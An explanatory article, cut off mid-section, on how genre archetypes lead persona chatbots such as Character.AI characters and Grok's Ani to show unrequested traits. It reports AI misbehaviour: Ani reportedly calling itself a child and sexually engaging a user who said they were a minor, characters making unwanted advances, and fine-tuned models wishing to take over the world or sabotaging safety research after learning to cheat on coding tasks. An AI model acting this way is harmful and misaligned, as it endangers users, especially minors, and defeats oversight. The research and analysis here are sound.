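# How character archetypes bring unsafe traits into AI personas

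## Persona products, character descriptions and archetypes

A persona product is a service in which people talk to a language model that plays a named character, such as a detective, a long-dead philosopher, a soldier from a video game or an invented boyfriend. On many of these services, another user created the character by typing a short text into a form, and the model plays whoever that text describes. The character, with its traits, history and manner, is the *persona*, and the text that defines it is the *character description*.

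The best-studied example is Character.AI, a US platform that two former Google engineers founded in 2021. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports over 20 million active users and 18 million characters, though both figures are rough because they come from a statistics website. The researchers themselves collected 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators, or about 17 each, from the site between April and August 2025. Use is very uneven. The median character in that collection had 733 exchanges of messages, while the median among the 1,468 most popular was nearly 29 million. In a press release about a court case, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice counts accounts rather than active users and reports more than 21 million in the US, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

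In October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it looks for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Both deals still need the court's approval. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, and the deals are expected to close around the end of that month.

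### From training to reply

Most of what a character can do comes from training that developers finished before anyone described the character. The first stage is *pretraining*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains as teaching a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

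Much of the text that a language model learns to predict consists of people talking, some of them real and some invented. The model predicts this text better if it has learned how different sorts of people talk. For example, after a line in which an old wizard growls that his pupil is late, the wizard is more likely to keep growling than to apologize.

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model on examples of good replies and on judgements about which of two replies is better. This teaches the model to answer more reliably and shapes what it refuses. The usual result is the *assistant persona*, the helpful default character that most people know from general chatbots. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats this assistant as one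 of the many characters that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. A company that sells roleplay can post-train for livelier fiction instead.

Neither stage need involve the particular character at all. A platform with millions of characters cannot practically train a model for each, so the same model plays the wizard in one conversation and the crime boss in another, and what separates them is mostly text. On Character.AI that text comes from five fields in the creation form, which Kieserman and colleagues recorded with their limits:

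| Field | Limit in characters | Required? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | Yes | Identifies the character in the chat |
| Tagline | 50 | No | Helps people find the character |
| Description | 500 | No | A few sentences about the character |
| Greeting | 4,096 | Yes | The character's first message |
| Definition | 32,000 | No | Backstory, and instructions on how to talk and act |

A creator can publish a character with only a name and an opening line. Here, "character description" means all the fields on the form, including the one called "description".

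Kieserman and colleagues tested which fields of the form reach the model. They made 40 copies of one character and wrote the age of 21 into a single field of each: ten in the tagline, ten in the description, ten in the greeting and ten in the definition. When asked how old they were, 39 copies gave the right age and one declined to answer. All four fields therefore reach the model, including the tagline, which a creator may have written purely as an advertisement. The team then made 50 copies whose fields disagreed about the age. No field consistently determined the answer, and as the number of conflicting ages rose, the character became more likely to give an age that was in none of the fields. The test was small and asked only one question, but it is a clear example of a character stating a fact about itself that nobody gave it.

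When a user opens a chat, the software puts the character description at the front, usually along with the company's own instructions. The character's greeting comes next, followed by the user's message. The model receives all of this as one long text and produces a reply token by token. It draws each token from the probabilities it has computed, so the same opening can lead to different replies. The software then adds the reply and the user's next message to the text, and the model continues from there. By the twentieth exchange, the model's own earlier replies may make up a large part of the text it is continuing.

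A model can take in only so much text at once. The documentation of SillyTavern, a program for running roleplay characters on a model of the user's choice, warns that a definition of 1,000 tokens halves the "memory" of a model with a limit of 2,048. A full 32,000-character definition, roughly 8,000 tokens at the usual four characters per token, would not fit into such a model at all. Current models can take in far more, but on any model a long description leaves less room for the conversation, and anything that no longer fits stops affecting the reply.

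### Who controls what

Three parties have a hand in a character: the company, the creator and the user.

The company has the most control, and almost none of it is visible in the chat. It decides which model the characters run on. In an August 2024 statement, which the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Character.AI said that it had at first pretrained and post-trained its own models, but would now use other developers' models more and put more of its effort into post-training. The company also designs the creation form, filters what goes into the form and what comes out of the model, and decides who may talk to characters. In 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with characters, the Newsweek reporter Giella writes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company has not always used its control well.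 Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the creation form had a basic keyword filter, but they still found a character whose description should have failed any child-safety check. They reported it, and it was still there several months later.

The creator writes the fields and chooses whether the character is public (the default), private or open only to people with the link. Creators can also hide the definition, so a user who meets a cruel character often cannot tell whether the creator asked for cruelty. The greeting may not be entirely the creator's work either, because one option on the form has the model write a new variation of it for each chat.

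The user supplies everything after the greeting, which gives them a lot of influence. They can change the subject, correct the character, take the scene somewhere the creator never imagined, or fill in a profile that describes themselves to the model. Some creators count on this. Kieserman and colleagues quote a popular description in which the creator invites users to make up the situation themselves.

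When a character behaved badly, users in the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read variously blamed the company, the creator and one another. Some creators accepted the blame and took characters offline to rework them. Others put disclaimers in their greetings, warning that they did not fully control what the character might say. These disclaimers have a point, because the creator writes only the opening and the user writes half the dialogue. As Kieserman and colleagues stress, the company's own model generates the risky content, whereas on a fan-fiction archive a person writes every line and the site only hosts it.

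### Archetypes and tropes

A model can turn a few lines of description into hours of consistent-seeming behaviour, and it may do this partly by drawing on genre. An *archetype* is a recurring character type in a genre, which readers recognise by traits that tend to appear together. For example, a thesis by David Laufer, cited by Kieserman and colleagues, reports that Character.AI creators commonly made masculine characters such as the mafia boyfriend dominant, cold, high-status and possessive. A *trope* is a recurring situation or plot device, such as enemies who become lovers, or two travellers who find that the inn has only one bed. Researchers are not strict about the difference. Kieserman and colleagues apply "trope" to unequal power within a couple and also to kidnapper characters, who would be an archetype under the definition here.

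An archetype is a set of traits that tend to occur together, so one or two of them can bring in the others. Knowing only that a character is grumpy reveals little about his other traits, since grumpy people may be generous or mean, clever or dim. But a grumpy wizard who teaches is probably secretly kind, because so many fantasy novels have put these traits together.

An archetype is also different from a stereotype, though people confuse the two and a character can involve both. A stereotype is a belief about real people, for instance that the members of some nation have hot tempers. It can be false, and it can harm the people it describes. An archetype is a pattern in stories, and some archetypes, such as the grumpy wizard, describe no real group. The crime boss of romantic fiction can carry a stereotype as well, because he often has a specified nationality, and Kieserman and colleagues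 point to early work suggesting that persona chatbots reinforce patriarchal ideas about gender. The distinction matters because one can challenge a stereotype with facts about the group, but a model that gives a fictional crime boss a violent temper is following the genre correctly, and may give the persona an unsafe trait by doing so.

Take a description of ten words: "Grumpy old wizard who reluctantly teaches magic to one apprentice." It would fit into Character.AI's description field seven times over. A reader who knows the genre will fill in most of the following without noticing:

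- He has a beard, a staff and a tower full of books.
- He is a man. (The ten words never settle this.)
- He talks in an old-fashioned way and answers questions with riddles.
- He is fond of the apprentice and would rather die than admit it.
- He is far more powerful than he lets on.
- An earlier pupil came to a bad end, and he blames himself.
- He keeps important things from the apprentice "until you are ready".
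- He sets tests that are more dangerous than he makes out.

The beard only affects his appearance. The last two items describe how he treats the person he is talking to, who in a persona product is the user. Outside the fantasy setting, they describe someone who withholds information and exposes a dependant to risk for the dependant's own good.

If a model playing this wizard began to keep secrets from the user, that would be an *unspecified trait*, meaning one that the persona shows although nothing in its description or instructions calls for it. Unspecified traits are not faults in themselves. A wizard limited to his ten-word description would be dull, and creators rely on the model to supply the rest. The worry is about archetypes associated with harmful traits. If the character were a possessive lover or a crime boss, the model could fill in jealousy, threats and control, directed at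 the user, from a description that mentions none of them.

Human readers infer traits that a description of a wizard leaves out, but this does not prove that language models do the same. The large study of Character.AI by Kieserman and colleagues cannot settle the question, because it analysed what creators wrote and not how the characters then behaved. They leave open how much a description affects behaviour at all, but they do report complaints from users. One Reddit user wanted a character who would fall in love slowly, paid her a single compliment, and received a marriage proposal. Others encountered flirtation in scenes they had set up as family ones. Users variously attributed this behaviour, which nobody had written, to inexperienced creators, provocation by the user, fan fiction in the training text, and bad habits that the characters had picked up from other people's chats. These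 explanations would call for different repairs, so it matters which is right.

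## Requested, implied and contradictory behaviour

Users who met unwanted behaviour could only guess where it came from. Someone who has the character description can narrow down the source by comparing the behaviour with the description. For example, the full description of an invented character, Luca, is "35, a mafia boss in an arranged marriage with you. Keeps his work secret. Never jealous." In his first conversation, Luca refuses to say where he has been, has one of his men follow the user home "for your safety", and sulks when the user mentions a colleague.

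Luca's behaviour falls into three categories. His description specifies secrecy, so that behaviour is *requested*. It never mentions a man who follows the user, but husbands of this type in romantic fiction routinely have their wives watched, so that behaviour is *implied*. The description rules out jealousy, so the sulking is *contradictory*. A complaint about Luca would probably treat all three as one fault, that he is controlling.

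A behaviour is requested if a line in the persona description asks for it, and readers can identify that line even if they have never read a romance novel. If the line causes the behaviour, deleting it should make the behaviour less frequent.

Implied behaviour isn't requested anywhere in the description, so testers can check for it by changing only Luca's occupation, from mafia boss to dentist. They then hold the same conversation many times with each version, because replies vary and a single one proves little. If the mafia boss keeps having the user followed and the dentist doesn't, the behaviour came from the archetype. It also helps to show the description to a few readers of the genre beforehand and have them write down what they expect, since almost anything looks implied in hindsight.

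Behaviour is contradictory only if a line in the description rules it out and the user did not push for it. If someone spends ten messages trying to make Luca jealous and succeeds, the user has overridden the description. That is worth knowing, but it is a different finding from jealousy that follows a remark about the weather. The swap also helps identify the cause. If the dentist sulks too, the cause is broader than the mafia genre, such as a tendency in the model to make every marriage melodramatic.

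The remedies also differ. A creator can fix requested behaviour by editing the text, and a company can refuse to accept the text. Adding a line such as "never has anyone followed" may stop implied behaviour. This seems much less likely to work for contradictory behaviour, because the text already prohibited it and the model did it anyway.

### What creators ask for

Creators request much of the behaviour that critics complain about. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million descriptions and analysed 2,468 in English. They chose the 1,468 most popular, by messages exchanged and by upvotes, and drew another 1,000 at random.

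| What the description set up | Most popular (1,468) | Random (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

One description can fall into several rows. The coders agreed closely overall (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.82), but they found unequal power harder to judge than unhealthy attachment, which is usually marked by a word like "possessive" or "obsessive". Such words are explicit requests for the behaviour, as is the description of a character who is abusive and hates the user, with an invitation to make him fall in love.

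The violence row is harder to interpret. The coders counted a description as violent if the character slapped someone or merely had a violent line of work, and the mafia characters qualified because of their work. The 22% therefore mixes requested violence with implied violence, and some of the crime boss descriptions may contain no violence beyond the job title.

Kieserman and colleagues stress that a description records how its creator wanted the character to act, so these figures are not rates of bad behaviour. Some of the 22% of popular characters described as violent may not have behaved violently, because the company's filters intervened or because the model tended not to produce violence, and some characters with gentle descriptions may have become violent. The share of popular characters that actually behave violently could be higher or lower than 22%.

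The gap between the two columns is also hard to interpret. Users may prefer jealous and dangerous characters, but popular characters may also have longer descriptions, which would give the coders more to find.

Young users ask for dark characters too. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 self-introductions and 148 other posts by people on Character.AI's official Discord server who gave their age as under 18. Of those who introduced themselves, 59% had created at least one character. Some had deliberately made a toxic best friend or an unstable boyfriend because they were bored, wanted to cry before school, or wanted to work off anger.

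From these posts Blake and colleagues drew seven archetypes:

- The Soother comforts the user.
- The Narrator runs a story with a whole cast.
- The Trickster is for absurd or taboo play.
- The Icon copies a celebrity or a fictional figure.
- The Dark Soul brings angst and moral trouble.
- The Proxy stands in for somebody the user knows.
- The Mirror is a version of the user.

These seven archetypes sort characters by what young people use them for, while archetypes like the mafia boss or the grumpy wizard are defined by traits that a genre bundles together. The mafia boss appears among the Tricksters, as somebody to test limits on. A romance reader would want him for something else, but his description could be the same in both cases. The seven types are therefore useful for working out whether a user wanted the behaviour, but much less useful for predicting what the model will add unasked.

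### What names and genres leave implied

Most creators write very little. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) gathered about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Only 33% had a description and only 4% had a definition, so most characters had just a name, a tagline and a greeting. Greetings can be long, but about 85% of the 2.1 million English greetings they analysed had 500 letters or fewer.

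So most characters come with only a few lines describing their behaviour, and the rest has to come from elsewhere, often from what the model associates with the name. By Lee and Joseph's strictest count, a quarter of the greetings belonged to characters from an existing work or to real celebrities, and by their loosest count more than half did. One of the most used characters on the site is Sukuna, a villain from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*, with 333 million chats. His full greeting is "Bow down before me, you fool." Whatever his other fields contain, a model trained on text about the manga has many examples of cruelty to draw on, and fans would expect it to use some of them.

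A situation can imply behaviour that a description doesn't state, just as a famous name can. Kieserman and colleagues hesitated over a description that established only the sexual orientation of some roommates and the fact that the user was living with them. They did not code it as intimate because nothing in it was explicitly so, though most readers can guess that it leads to romance. The 63% in the table is therefore probably an undercount of the descriptions that point towards romance.

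To find situations that recur across fandoms, Lee and Joseph masked the names in the shorter greetings and used software to group those with similar meanings. The most popular romantic group was about shy crushes at school. Another large theme was boyfriends and husbands, who ranged from supportive to jealous to abusive. Several groups involved arranged marriages, often to a prince or a mafia boss. The grouping was rough, since human readers picked the same trope as the software only 69% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The results are better for ranking tropes than for estimating how common each one is.

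The same study examined how much power greetings give the user. Two graduate students who did not know its purpose each read 300 greetings and compared the user with the character and anyone else in the scene. They judged the user less powerful in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%. A greeting can make the user the target of an archetype's bad traits. If it casts the user as a new employee, a captive or an unwilling bride, it implies that the character will treat the user as the genre usually treats such a person.

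None of this shows that models do fill in the traits, only that the opportunity is enormous.

### The companion Ani

Ani is harder to classify than Luca. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added Ani to its chatbot Grok as a companion for paying users on 14 July 2025. Ani appears as a young, blonde, anime-style woman, plays the user's girlfriend, and has a sexual mode.

On the day of the launch, the X account Tech Dev Notes posted what it claimed were Ani's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. An anonymous post is weak evidence by itself, but in August 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for a range of personas, including Ani. That makes the leak much more credible. More than one version seems to have circulated. In *xAI Ani System Prompt*, a copy on a blog, Ani is the user's girlfriend,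 while in *Ani*, a profile by Tech Dev Notes, she secretly wishes to be. Both describe her as 22, possessive and codependent.

The blog copy of the prompt calls Ani "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", tells her to shout expletives when jealous, and has her expect the user's undivided adoration. It also calls for sexually explicit content, which Ani should initiate most of the time, and discourages asking whether the user is comfortable with a topic. If the leak is genuine, xAI explicitly requested the jealousy, though someone who encountered it without seeing the prompt might well have attributed it to the romance novels in the training text.

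Even so, the underlining test is hard to apply because the prompt contradicts itself. In one place Ani has only just met the user and is relaxed and slightly flirty, but in another she is in a committed relationship and crazy in love. If the user is rude, one line has her turn cold and distant, while another has her shout expletives. Whichever she does, one line requests it and another contradicts it. A model could hardly follow the whole prompt, and the earlier experiment with conflicting ages suggests that its choice would not be consistent.

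Ani's prompt contains no instruction to be a child. Its first sentence gives an age of 22 and includes the words "girly" and "cute", and a later line adds blonde pigtails. Yet the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which The Independent describes as an anti-pornography nonprofit, reported that the character described itself as a child. If so, the behaviour contradicts the stated age. It is arguably also partly implied, because NCOSE objected to the character's "childlike" look and manner as well, and a stated age does not settle how old a character seems. The swap could separate these readings by keeping the age of 22, removing "girly", "cute" and the pigtails, and checking whether the behaviour goes away.

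According to Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*, an NCOSE employee needed only "minimal testing" to get Ani to call itself a child and voice a violent sexual theme, before the sexual mode was on. NCOSE's *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification* repeated the claim in October 2025. Neither account includes a transcript, the tester's messages or the number of attempts. The notes to an NCOSE podcast, *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions*, describe "getting the bot to" describe itself this way or play along, which suggests that the tester was steering it. The British broadcaster LBC reported that Ani "will roleplay as a child", which is a stronger claim than NCOSE's wording supports.

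One success in such a test shows that the failure is possible, which is serious at any frequency in a sexualised product, but is almost no evidence of how often it happens. If Ani gave such an answer in one conversation out of twenty, a tester would have a 40% chance of seeing it at least once in ten conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 64% chance in twenty. "Minimal testing" could mean one conversation or twenty. Leading questions make the result even less informative, because they can raise the rate many times over, and the test then mostly measures how readily the model agrees with people. NCOSE was also campaigning against the product and had a strong reason to publicise the worst reply it got. That doesn't make the report false, and Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* also describes a Grok companion that strayed from its role, a teen-facing one that took on the adult companions' behaviour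 in long chats.

The test is therefore poor evidence that Ani commonly did this, and fairly good evidence that its stated age was a weak barrier.

LBC's test is easier to classify. Its tester told Ani that they were under age, and Ani kept responding sexually as the tester pursued the subject. The leaked prompt requires sexual content and has no exception for users who say they are minors, so this behaviour is close to requested. It was the worst result of the episode, and it may be explainable without any theory about archetypes.

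### How far orders and steering explain it

One explanation, which has a lot of support, is that characters mostly behave badly because a creator ordered it or a user steered them into it. Ani's jealousy was written into the prompt. Roughly a fifth of popular descriptions on Character.AI set up violence, and nearly as many set up an unhealthy attachment. In the 2,078 Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues analysed, complaints that characters were not sexual enough far outnumbered complaints that they were too sexual, and some users traded advice on getting past the filters. Some of the young Discord users whom Blake and colleagues studied described insulting a character just to see how it would react. A screenshot of the reply alone would look like an unprovoked attack.

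But it is hard to see some users as steering their characters, because the characters acted against what these users wanted or had described. A 13-year-old on the Discord server complained that characters kept getting jealous and "DONT ACT LIKE HOW THE DESCRIPTION SAYS". Other users had set up scenes between siblings, or between a child and a foster parent, and reported that the characters made unwanted romantic or sexual advances, which they found distressing. Users who had described themselves as gay or asexual found that characters fell in love with them anyway.

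The most telling complaint may be one user's harmless observation that a character described as using a wheelchair will still walk and run, and that blind characters suddenly see. Neither creators nor users request or hint at this behaviour. Perhaps the model falls back on what characters in stories usually do, since most of them can walk. If the model can contradict a plain physical fact in a character's description, it can presumably also contradict a line such as "never jealous".

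Characters also sometimes behave better than their descriptions request. One young user begged the company to "make villain bots actually evil", because characters written as wicked would suddenly develop morals and refuse to kill anyone. This is contradictory behaviour by the same test as Luca's sulking. It is a problem for the deflating view, because the villains would stay wicked if descriptions simply dictated behaviour.

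None of these complaints is strong evidence on its own. They come from enthusiasts who chose to post, and a post rarely includes the whole conversation. A user who cannot see a character's hidden definition may also be wrong about what the creator requested. Even the family scenes are not all clear-cut, because Kieserman and colleagues found that some descriptions of family relationships already hinted at intimacy. Blake and colleagues attributed the unwanted romance to a model that is biased towards it and follows the creator's text poorly, and to gaps in moderation. Their explanation is reasonable, but they inferred it from the complaints and did not test it.

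The conflicting-ages experiment has the opposite weakness. The researchers controlled both the fields and the question, so neither a careless creator nor a pushy user can explain the invented ages. But a wrong age is a trivial fault, and the researchers made the descriptions contradictory on purpose. One exchange from the same experiment is closer to the complaints, though it is only a single conversation. A researcher asked a test character how old it was, and the conversation quickly took on intimate undertones. Unless something else in the character's description invited it, the romance was an unrequested response to a neutral question.

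Controlled studies have shown contradictory behaviour only in trivial cases, and the evidence for serious cases is uncontrolled. The evidence for implied behaviour is even weaker. The deflating view cannot explain a mafia husband who has the user followed when neither the description nor the user mentioned it, but these studies do not document such a case. They found many crime bosses, but none tested whether a character behaved differently when its occupation was changed from crime boss to, for example, dentist.

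## How a model infers traits from an archetype

There is a fairly simple argument that swapping the crime boss for a dentist should make a difference:

1. To predict text well, a model has to model the characters in it.
2. In fiction, traits come in clusters.
3. A short description fits many characters.
4. Post-training does not remove the clusters.
5. So a model that plays a briefly described character will fill the gaps with the genre's usual traits.

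Here, a model "infers" a trait when the description makes that trait more likely to appear in its replies. This need not involve anything like human reasoning.

### The premises and their weak points

Stories about people who want different things give the strongest support for premise 1. Marks and colleagues show a passage written by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model probably couldn't produce such passages reliably without tracking what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

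A model can infer traits from an archetype even if it has learned only which words go together and nothing about people. If possessive husbands and hired watchers keep turning up in the same books, such a model will put them together too. A sceptic can argue that models have learned only this much, since they make mistakes that no person would make. Some state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while solving much harder problems, and some users met characters in wheelchairs who got up and walked. Marks and colleagues answer that a limited author can write a character badly and still be trying to write the character. That is reasonable, but it makes their view hard to test, because any behaviour that doesn't fit a character can count as poor writing.

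The evidence for premise 2 comes from a personality-quiz website, where volunteers rated 2,000 fictional characters from 341 stories on 464 scales, such as "wild" to "tame". In *Archetypometrics*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues reduced the scales to six dimensions, which account for about 75% of the variation in the ratings, according to figures in *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). If the traits were unrelated, six dimensions out of 464 would account for only a few per cent. One of the six runs from safe, pure, virtuous and humble to dangerous, depraved, corrupt and arrogant. A reader who knows only that a character is a crime boss, and therefore dangerous, can guess that he is also arrogant.

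The clusters might reflect the volunteers' impressions more than the characters' behaviour, since someone who dislikes a character may rate him badly on everything, whatever he does on screen. This matters less for a model, which also trains on reviews, fan wikis and fan fiction whose writers presumably share those impressions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that traits that go together in the same website's ratings also go together inside a small post-trained model (a correlation of 0.77). More serious limitations are that the characters come mostly from Western film and television, and that six broad dimensions cannot show specific behaviour, such as how often the husband in a mafia romance has his wife followed.

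Premise 3 seems almost too obvious to need evidence, since most creators write so little. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare the model to an experienced detective who hears a suspect's age, sex and occupation and guesses the rest. They gave personality tests to models playing people with profiles of varying detail. The more detailed the profile, the more stable the resulting personality, so a thin profile leaves more of the personality open.

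Some short descriptions leave very little open, though. The one-word description "Sukuna" fits only one villain. A model may also play nearly every mafia boss as the same stock figure, even when the description allows others. That would make premise 3 irrelevant but wouldn't be reassuring, because the stock figure may well be the controlling one.

The most direct evidence for premise 4 comes from *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven pairs of small models before and after post-training. The researchers told each model to answer as a certain kind of person, changed one attribute, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers moved. Across the 57 attributes they tested, the effects generally kept their direction after post-training, and their average size ranged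 from 0.76 to 4.96 times their size before it. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that models encode emotion about equally well before and after post-training.

However, Zhou and colleagues tested attributes of ordinary people, which developers have little reason to train away. Developers do have strong reason to stop a model from threatening users, and they can train it not to act on the harmful traits in a cluster without removing the cluster. Such training can affect what a model writes even outside its role as an assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of instructions for making a biological weapon, formatted as an ordinary document with no assistant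 in it, the model always changed the subject. The villains who refused to kill anyone may be another example. The possibility that training suppresses unsafe traits in this way seems to be the best objection to the whole argument, and only tests on models in character can show how strong it is.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is a little too strong. The model can use genre to fill gaps in a character's description, but it could also use the assistant persona's habits, the company's instructions or whatever the user seems to want. If a user writes frightened replies from the start, the model may play a frightening husband whatever the description says.

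### The protective mafia boss

A formula makes the argument easier to check:

P(trait | description) = Σ P(trait | type) × P(type | description)

The sum has one term for each type of character that the description could fit. Each term is the chance that a character of that type has the trait, multiplied by the chance that the description refers to that type.

Suppose the description is "protective mafia boss" and the trait is spying on a partner. All the numbers here are invented.

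| Type | Chance of the type | Chance that this type spies | Chance that a description of this type includes "respects boundaries" | Chance of the type once the line is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Gentle | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Parody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.11 |

With the original description, the boss would spy about a third of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.325), even though spying isn't in the description.

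Now the creator adds "respects boundaries". By Bayes' rule, we find each type's new chance by multiplying its old chance by the chance that a description of that type would include this line, then dividing by the sum of these products for all the types. For the controlling type, the product is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the sum is 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.27, so its new chance is about 0.22. The gentle type is now the most likely, and the chance of spying falls to about 0.16.

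That halves the risk, but further lines of the same kind help less and less. A second line with the same likelihoods, such as "trusts his wife", would bring the chance down to about 0.08. More such lines could never bring it below 0.05, because even the gentle boss has a 0.05 chance of spying.

A lapse is more worrying because it makes further lapses more likely. Suppose the boss has the "respects boundaries" line but spies anyway in the first scene. The model then continues from a text that includes the spying, which is good evidence that he is the controlling type. The same calculation now puts the chance that he spies in the next scene at 0.375, which is higher than it was before the creator added the line.

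These calculations assume that the description affects the behaviour only by changing the probability of each type. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in its version of the formula, which replaces the three types with a continuous range of possible personas. The assumption is probably too strict for a line that names the behaviour. "Never has anyone followed" should make even a controlling boss less likely to spy, so it should reduce spying more than a general remark about boundaries would. If the line in the example also halved the chance of spying within each type, the result would be 0.08 instead of 0.16.

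Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between cases where the model selects an unsuitable persona and cases where it selects a suitable one but plays it badly. If a gentle boss spies because the model has taken him for a controlling one, the model has selected the wrong persona. When a character who uses a wheelchair walks, it is more plausible that the model has played a suitable persona badly, and adjusting the character types would not fix that.

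### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues gave the fullest statement of this way of thinking in the *persona selection model*, published for Anthropic in February 2026. In this theory, the assistant is one of many simulated characters. Post-training selects and refines this character, whose traits then largely explain what the assistant does. The theory also predicts the side effects of training. Training on an example should make the assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message.

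Marks and colleagues say the idea isn't original to them and credit several earlier writers, among them janus and nostalgebraist, both pseudonymous. In 2022, janus described language models as simulators and argued that goals belong to the simulated characters, not to the simulator. In 2025, nostalgebraist argued that developers had asked models to play an assistant whose inner life nobody had written, so the models, as with the ten-word wizard, had to make one up.

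If this is right, even the assistant persona should show traits its developers didn't specify, and it does. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic is very unlikely to have trained it to say it wears a blazer. The model filled in the clothes because a human shopkeeper would wear them.

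The "paperclips" case is more famous, and easy to overstate. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, but they wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, as a reminder not to reveal its "secret goal". The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, then gave an innocuous answer. An AI that wants to turn the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and it is very unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded this goal. The researchers' text already implied a secret goal, so the model supplied only its content, and it chose the goal that AIs with secret goals usually have in the text it learned from. Marks and colleagues add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express the same ambition, which would be stronger evidence, but they give no figures for how often this happens.

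The theory is about the assistant, so applying it to a persona product also requires considering how the model plays the persona. The model may play the mafia boss directly, or it may play the assistant playing the mafia boss. For the second case, Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who keep their own aims out of the part, from unfaithful ones, who don't. A faithful actor would make the two cases look the same from outside, while an unfaithful one would give its villains scruples that don't fit the part.

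### Old bird names and insecure code

The theory's best evidence comes from *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered as if it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. Marks and colleagues report that it claimed the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889.

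Old bird names and an outdated number of states are connected only through the sort of person who would use both. As in the mafia boss example, the model infers a type of speaker from one trait, then infers another trait from that type. The experiment is also useful because it involves no harmful behavior. Weakened safety training is always a possible explanation when fine-tuning makes a model behave badly, but it doesn't fit here because no developer trains a model to know that there are 50 states as a safety measure.

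Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations that were not about code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Other kinds of training data can also cause it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions the same effect from risky financial advice, and Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and went on to sabotage safety research.

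The persona selection model explains this by noting that people who slip security holes into a stranger's program are more often malicious than people who don't. One can object that most insecure code comes from people who are careless or in a hurry, so a supporter of the theory could also have claimed success if the language model had stayed friendly.

The formula can answer part of this objection. In another invented example, 90% of programmers are competent and write insecure code 1% of the time, 9.9% are careless and write it 30% of the time, and 0.1% are malicious and write it 90% of the time. After one insecure program, the chance that its author is careless is 75%. The chance that the author is malicious is only 2.3%, but that is 23 times what it was before. The theory therefore predicts a rise in malice even if carelessness remains the better guess. The security holes in the actual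 training examples also tend to have no apparent reason, which looks less like carelessness.

The rest of the objection stands. These explanations came after the results, and some results are hard to fit to them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also made the model more likely to give malicious answers, while training on popular tastes did not. Perhaps villains have eccentric tastes in enough stories that the model infers a villain's other traits from such tastes. This explanation is appealing, but it would have been a bold prediction to make before the experiment.

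### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting*, a remedy for emergent misalignment, is also evidence for the theory. The developer puts an instruction asking for the bad behaviour before each training example, then removes the instruction after training.

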